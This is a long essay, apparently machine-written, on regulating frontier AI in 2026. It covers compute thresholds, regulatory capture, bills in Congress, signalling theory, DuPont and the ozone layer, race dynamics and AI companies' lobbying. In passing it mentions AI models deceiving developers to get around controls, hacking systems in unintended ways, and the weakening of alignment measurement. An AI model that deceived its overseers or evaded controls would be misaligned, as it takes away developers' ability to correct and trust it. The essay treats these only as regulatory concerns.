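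An international inspector would still need national agencies. The IAEA relies on each country to keep accounts of its own nuclear material, which inspectors then check. A country can also extend its rules abroad, as the United States does in aviation. The FAA judges whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, and when it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States for more than two years. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system, in which an international organisation would certify each country's AI regulation and members would restrict AI trade with countries that failed. This would put pressure on countries that depend on American technology or customers, but much less on China.

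### What a compute threshold covers

Amodei's June proposal gives no figure for its compute threshold. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

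A hypothetical model, Heron, uses 400 billion parameters on every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. This initial training requires 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 72% of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. If the developer then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on its scores on practice tasks, the total rises to 1.12 × 10²⁶. SB 53 counts this later training, so the law would cover Heron.

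More efficient training weakens the threshold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, although their data were consistent with five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match Heron two years later with an eighth of the compute, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. Even if a model needs 10²⁷ operations today, ten times the threshold, a developer could match it with less compute than the threshold after about 27 months. Distillation can weaken the threshold faster, because it avoids much of the compute used in the original training.

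Repeatedly lowering the compute threshold would bring in many ordinary models trained with less efficient methods. It makes more sense to use compute as a first filter and then test what the model can do. The law would also need a second trigger for efficient models that fall below the threshold, such as a duty to report dangerous abilities regardless of training compute.

### Stigler's theory of capture

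The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to a few companies, which lobby hard for it, while the cost falls on millions of customers who each lose too little to fight back. Stigler thought industries also wanted subsidies, help in keeping prices up, and control over substitutes, as when butter producers wanted to suppress margarine. Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976 by adding that politicians also need consumers' votes, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants.

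American aviation offers examples of both regulatory capture and useful licensing. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a separate agency from the FAA, decided which airlines could fly which routes. It received 79 applications from would-be airlines between 1950 and 1974 and approved none. After Congress ended these controls, many new airlines started flying even though they still needed safety certificates from the FAA. So a safety licence need not keep out competitors, as long as the agency cannot refuse a safe product because the market already has enough suppliers.

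### Would licensing favour the leading AI companies?

At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the smallest the law would cover, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If a licence cost $10 million per model in tests, staff and legal work, it would add 7% to the cost of that run, but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. This would put the smaller company at a disadvantage, but the cost of training is a much bigger barrier to newcomers.

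Waiting for approval could cost a company more than the licence itself. A start-up that spends $50 million a month would use up $150 million during a three-month review, possibly with nothing to sell, while an established company could keep selling its older models. An agency could reduce the established company's advantage by setting a deadline for its decisions.

Computing also gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. It misses models efficient enough to stay below it. Lawmakers have tried to protect small developers with financial tests. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A draft federal bill in June set a floor of $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

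But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. *Congress moves at tech pace* put the value of Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, and a laboratory like it could build a very powerful model before selling anything. The version of the bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, instead looked at how much a developer spends on AI research. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says this would spare "smaller innovators" unnecessary paperwork.

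Exemptions give less help to developers of open-weight models near the frontier. These models are the main cheap substitute for the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. A regulator has good reason to be stricter about weights that nobody can recall after release, but strict rules would also remove some of the closed developers' toughest competition. The Commerce Department's 2024 test of added danger would be fairest if it applied the same limit to open and closed models.

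### Sacks's charge and the replies

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", and said the strategy was hurting start-ups. Later that month, Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

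The November plan itself supports a better reply, because it would leave Anthropic exposed to state laws and lawsuits. Amodei's waiting period for new models would also hold back the leading companies most, because their competitors could use that time to catch up.

Sacks has a stronger case on capability thresholds. A leading company that has crossed a threshold may have a safety case ready and staff who know the evaluators, while the next company starts with neither. If the agency raised its standards after the leader had passed, the newcomer would face a harder test for an equally capable model. To prevent this, the agency would have to apply new standards to models already on sale.

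Companies can also use their influence to remove or weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anthropic's October draft fits this description better than it fits Sacks's charge, because it would have made blocking a model harder and overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

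The voluntary approach that Sacks prefers is also open to corrosive capture, because companies can influence their own promises even more easily than they can influence a law.

A company can also gain from a rule that is right. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that were damaging the ozone layer, endorsed international limits, expecting to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Whatever DuPont's motives, scientists could measure for themselves whether CFCs were destroying ozone. Independent tests of AI models would let governments judge Anthropic's warnings in the same way.

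### What the White House has adopted

The Trump administration has rejected licensing but adopted several parts of it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills' *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Mills also reports that the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models later that month was the first to apply directly to a model's weights.

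In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies and produced a voluntary framework for government review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy. They had reason to be, because a private arrangement favours the companies that attended the meeting, whereas a published licence lets every company prepare for the same test.

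The White House Accord of 29 September is public but undemanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, besides the internal controls and audits described earlier, the companies should make sure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which resembles the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning. The external auditor is a weaker version of Amodei's embedded evaluator. The accord omits the powers that would make these checks enforceable: licensing, blocking a model and imposing a slowdown.

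The signatories disagree with Sacks, the president's adviser, about what the accord means. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports, while Amodei saw the accord as a first step. The text supports both readings, because it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The administration has since become more demanding. The White House's SI Force, named after Trump's term "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

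### Three bills in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, Congress had three main proposals, none of which had become law, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently.

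| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval or standards | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
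| Company ideas it contains | Anthropic's private evaluators, OpenAI's independent assessments | The licences that Altman and Microsoft proposed in 2023 | Amodei's embedded evaluators, pacing and liability |
| Company ideas it rejects | OpenAI's and Google's request to override state laws | The same request, and Altman's 2025 opposition to prior approval | The same request, Hassabis's industry-funded body, and Zuckerberg's view that each laboratory should set its own pace |

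Between June and July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They also added deception, which the June draft had left out. Incidents now include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

That version also addressed the problem of auditors favouring the companies they check. A new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether they remained independent of those companies. This is much closer to the Gujarat experiment than Anthropic's draft is, though it would work better if the regulator also assigned the auditors.

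According to ArcaMax, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the government's testing centre, plus fees from licensing evaluators. That annual sum would be less than the $140 million cost of one training run at the threshold, so the centre could not test many large models thoroughly by itself.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. His bill is closest to the FAA model because it requires developers to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, it would mainly help by replacing private bargaining with rules that courts and competitors can examine.

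The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. It comes closest to Amodei's plan, but its sponsors published their outline on 19 November, 11 days before he published his. Amodei would let private organisations supply the evaluators, whereas the bill would send in the government's own. Jacobs explains the government's role by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which could cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

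CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so CAISI could impose the kind of cap Lifland prefers. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills creates an international inspector. The United States would have a regulator whose decisions other countries could recognise, but OpenAI's international forum and Anthropic's coalition would both need separate agreements.

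Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, most provisions would take effect in September 2028, later than Amodei expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses". The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but would at first have to do so without the act's evaluators and safety standards.

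## Why a company's statements and its later conduct can differ

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the pace of American AI development depends mostly on what the companies choose to do. A company may break a promise because it was lying, because its interests stopped matching the public's, because its rivals refused to slow down, or because the executive who made the promise lacked the power to keep it.

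### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker faces no penalty for making it or going back on it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth.

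Suppose the danger from a model can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer knows the danger but wants rules 10 points stricter, perhaps because stricter rules would hurt its competitors more than itself. If the regulator believed the exact figures it was given, a developer that measured 40 would report 50. The regulator would learn to discount the reports, the developer would exaggerate more, and the figures would soon be useless to the regulator.

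A vaguer message can still be credible. The developer says "low" if the danger is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The regulator then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. A developer that measures exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from both, so either message serves it equally well. At any other level of danger, the honest message gets it closer to the strictness it wants. But if the developer wants rules 25 or more points too strict, even this vaguer message is no longer credible.

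The direction of the bias also matters. If the developer wants rules 10 points too lenient, the dividing line moves from 30 to 70, so "high" means a danger of at least 70. A warning is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a company that would rather avoid regulation. If Sacks is right that Anthropic would profit from strict rules, Congress should be more alarmed by a warning from Meta than by the same warning from Anthropic, and should find Anthropic more believable when it calls a danger small.

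MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that cheap talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome and nothing when their interests are directly opposed. AI developers and governments are between these extremes because neither wants a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much profit developers should give up to avoid one.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end are facts that a speaker can withhold but not falsify, such as a complete record of what an AI agent did. If a regulator knows that a company has test results and the company refuses to show them, the regulator can reasonably assume they are bad. Embedded evaluators would help because they would know which results exist.

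Securities filings are moderately credible evidence of a company's views, because lying in them is possible but expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nonetheless thinks the company played down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A month after the prospectus, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He can consistently pursue it and ask for a limit if the limit also applies to Anthropic's competitors.

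### How much words and acts should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is sincere, meaning that it really wants slower development and would give up a lot of money for it. The company then publishes an essay calling for a slowdown. Bayes' rule shows how much the observer should update:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If we start with a 30% probability that a company is sincere, and 90% of sincere companies and 70% of insincere ones would publish the essay, dividing 90% by 70% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.29. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by this ratio gives odds of 0.55, or a 36% probability that the company is sincere. The increase is small because most insincere companies would publish the essay too.

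A costly signal is an act that would be so expensive for an insincere company that doing it is evidence of sincerity. The table uses illustrative figures to compare a costly signal with the essay.

| What the company does | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Chance that it is sincere, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a slowdown | 90% | 70% | 36% |
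| Takes a costly step | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Passes up the chance to take that step | 40% | 90% | 16% |

A company's inaction can be better evidence of its intentions than an essay. A second essay would add almost nothing, since a company that has published one will probably publish another whether or not it means what it says.

A company's actions can be hard to interpret. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. An insincere company would probably have given in, so the refusal is good evidence that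 Anthropic will lose business over a principle. It is weaker evidence that the company would delay a model, because it would then also lose ground to its rivals.

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is more ambiguous. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, and in October Parekh (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that investors could now expect OpenAI's listing the following year. A company that was insincere about safety might also choose to wait a few months.

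### Bootleggers and Baptists

Even a company that tells the truth may support a rule for private reasons. The best-known account of this is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In it, Yandle recalled reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s. He expected businesses to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed.

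His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition that day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

In the debate over slowing AI, safety campaigners most resemble the Baptists, who support a restriction on moral grounds, and the leading developers could be the bootleggers, who profit from it. A joint slowdown would let each leader sell its current models for longer before paying to train new ones. But one company can have both motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei wrote his essay.

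The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory is most useful for predicting what a company will do once lawmakers start writing the details. Baptists want people to drink less, so they would support arresting bootleggers, while bootleggers want the bars to be closed but not to be arrested themselves. By the same logic, a developer that supports a slowdown for commercial reasons would favour limits on new competitors and resist limits on its own internal research. Amodei's proposed waiting period does not fit that prediction well.

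A law that bootleggers support may still reduce drunkenness. But Yandle's theory suggests that a company will keep supporting a rule only as long as the rule is profitable, unless the company has other reasons to want it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's support for limits on CFCs is a good historical test, because scientists later settled whether the danger was real. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs the company's decisions. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it didn't define what research would count.

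For the next decade, DuPont mostly argued for waiting. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider restrictions in 1980, the company helped organise a trade association to resist them. It then stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their advice to cap production, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

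DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. It made little money from ordinary CFCs, whose prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to be too difficult for most competitors to make, but customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs. It also feared that, without a treaty, the United States would impose stricter rules of its own.

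DuPont still wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a cut of half by the end of the century. In a March 1988 letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical case study from Greenpeace, the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

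A DuPont official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had already seen in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes. Smith (1998) concludes that DuPont put its shareholders first from 1975 to 1995, which would explain both its resistance and its support.

The policy was still sound, because the case for it did not depend on DuPont's honesty. Scientists flew aircraft through the ozone hole and found the chlorine compound that linked it to CFCs. Governments also refused to let the company decide how far the rules should go. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and the US government moved its own deadline up to 1995. Policymakers can therefore accept a company's support for a rule without adopting the version that suits the company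 best.

AI policymakers have a harder job, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model as freely as scientists measured the ozone layer.

Competition also shaped DuPont's position. In the 1970s the United States restricted CFCs in aerosol cans while European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol therefore depended on an assurance that European companies would not gain an advantage from it. AI developers ask for a similar assurance when they say they will slow down if their rivals do.

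### Why a sincere developer may still race

In this example, two developers must each decide whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rate each outcome for the developer making the choice, counting both profit and safety. They are illustrative, but their order is plausible.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 3 | 1 |
| **Developer races** | 4 | 2 |

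Here, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival paces, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced.

Now suppose the developer believes that racing could cause a disaster, and that this risk cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If the rival paces, pacing is now better. But the developer still has to guess what the rival will do. If p is the chance that the rival paces:

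- pacing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Pacing is the better choice for a developer only when p, the probability that its rival also paces, is more than two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race expects a payoff of 2 from pacing and 2.25 from racing, so it races, even though it may have been sincere when it called for a slowdown.

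More rivals make the problem worse. Suppose a slowdown fails if even one rival keeps racing. If a developer has three rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all three do so is only 51%. Each rival would need to be about 87% likely to slow down before slowing down was the developer's better choice.

Verification can change a sincere developer's behavior without changing its goals. If inspectors can show that the rival is pacing, p rises above two thirds and the developer paces too. Quick detection also makes misplaced trust less harmful. If the developer can discover that its rival is racing and speed up again, pacing alone might be worth 1.8 instead of 1. Pacing is then the better choice whenever p is above 29%.

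But verification is not enough if racing alone is still worth 4, because a developer would then race even if it knew for certain that its rival was pacing. It would slow down only if racing also brought a penalty worth more than 1, such as a large fine or the loss of a licence.

When a company says it would slow down if others did, it is claiming that it would rather slow down with them than be the only one racing. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark which, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, said that the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A sincere developer with that preference would say this, but an insincere one could safely say it too if it expected a competitor to refuse, because then it would never have to keep the promise.

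A better test is whether the company helps bring about the condition it has set. It could pay for research on verification, let inspectors try out their methods in its data centres, or support penalties that would apply to itself. A company that only wanted an excuse to race would have little reason to do any of these.

### What leaders may be unable to deliver

Even a chief executive who wants to slow down needs money, legal permission and cooperative staff. These constraints are real, but leaders can exaggerate them.

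Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When a listed company announces that it will delay a model, its share price can fall within minutes. A lower price makes raising money more expensive and the shares the company offers new employees less attractive.

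However, Anthropic's investors have little formal power to stop a slowdown. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the company's directors. On most other matters, the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes. Amodei could therefore disappoint investors without losing his job. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public duty.

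Anthropic's spending commitments may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts its promised payments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about six times the $131 billion it had on hand and nearly 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could use that computing power to serve customers or do safety research while it slowed the training of new models. But it can pay for the computing power only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which would be harder if a competitor released a much better model.

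Competition law limits agreements between companies, but not decisions that each makes alone. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation.

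Even a public offer to slow down if competitors do can carry legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting a rival to collude after its chief executive explained on a call with investors the terms on which it would stop a price war. A proposal to delay dangerous models has a far better justification, but a company's lawyers might still advise it to say less.

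Companies can avoid much of this risk by asking the government to impose the slowdown, since American antitrust law generally protects lobbying. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the customers suing the four developers over the alleged agreement do not object to the companies asking for regulation. ABC News reported in September that Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for a law or an exemption before it works on safety. Competition law may explain why the companies have not agreed on a common pace, but it does not excuse a company that breaks a promise to slow down on its own.

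The person who made a promise may also not be in charge when the company has to keep it. Hassabis, who endorsed a slowdown in September, had already given up day-to-day control of Google's models. Anthropic's founders are more secure for now, but Mowshowitz notes that the trust will take over once enough of them leave. He considers it a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety, so a future board might interpret Amodei's promises more loosely.

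In practice, employees can overrule a board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason, as well as loyalty, to support him.

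In 2026 some of the pressure from staff favoured caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September after three years training models there and at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mok reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon gave up his job to make his point, and Hubinger criticised his own employer's readiness, so both statements are stronger evidence than an essay that helps its author's company.

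More than two dozen people told Mills that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

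The report does not show how common these doubts are, because the sources are anonymous and "many" could mean a small fraction of the staff. But the employees have a financial reason to keep quiet. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. That was five days before the report on the doubts appeared, and most employees still held the bulk of their shares, so they stood to lose money if the price fell.

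Some employees discussed keeping the most powerful models for internal use. A company that did this could truthfully say it had not released a dangerous model, even as it used that model to build a stronger one. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Employees who object can resign, speak to journalists or refuse to work on a model, and companies take this seriously because skilled researchers are hard to replace. But if the most worried researchers leave, those who remain may be less cautious. As models do more of the research, companies will also need fewer people who could stop it by refusing to work.

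## Lobbying and political spending compared with public positions

A company's requests to legislators are a useful check on its public statements. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, perhaps because it is badly drafted or duplicates another law.

A company's conduct over several bills can show whether it opposes all binding rules or only certain provisions. If it objects only to certain provisions, it should say which ones and drop its opposition if lawmakers fix them. It should also support some binding rules early enough to help them pass. If it wants Congress to act instead of the states, it should back a federal law that imposes real duties, not just one that cancels state laws. Its leaders should not be paying to defeat politicians who write the kind of law it says it wants.

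### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The article appeared in June 2023, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation. The draft AI Act put strict duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

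The company also asked officials to scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, because another part of the Act already required labels. It asked for exemptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions. It also asked to be allowed to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment.

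OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and created a category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, rather than treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported this category.

The white paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it first appears, because OpenAI wrote it eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and he wanted licences only for models above a high threshold, which GPT-3 would probably not have reached. The request about safety updates was sensible, since a company should not have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault. But a European Commission source said that at a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In May 2023, the same month as his Senate testimony,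 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Musk supported, is a better test because lawmakers changed it in response to criticism. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company objected to creating a state agency for frontier models and to penalizing poor safety practices before they caused harm. It preferred to let companies design their own safeguards and to hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed.

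In August legislators dropped the agency from the bill and stopped the state's attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". On 21 August Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

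OpenAI sent a letter opposing the amended bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the security of frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies could not avoid the law by leaving, because it would apply to anyone doing business in the state. Kwon's argument for federal regulation was more serious, but no amendment to a state bill could have addressed it.

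That month OpenAI did support another California bill, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. So it was willing to accept some state regulation, but not a safety law with liability for catastrophic harm. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Meta warned that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

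Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits before the endorsement, so the endorsement doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted one.

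In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The change could have avoided duplicate paperwork, but OpenAI had already signed both, so it would have added little or nothing to the company's existing duties. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the law's provisions for coordinating with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

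*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports a more serious accusation from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while legislators were debating the bill. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode for documents, including some about SB 53. The company said it wanted to know who was funding a group that had sided with Musk in court, and Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill. An interest in Encode's funding would explain some of these demands, but not the request for the group's messages about SB 53.

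New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried that large fines for minor, technical violations would threaten smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, replied that it applied only to companies spending very large sums on training.

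Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed the revised act. Their welcome is poor evidence that either company wanted the stronger version, since neither had endorsed it when support might have helped.

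### Federal preemption

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without a federal safety law to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. That June, Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

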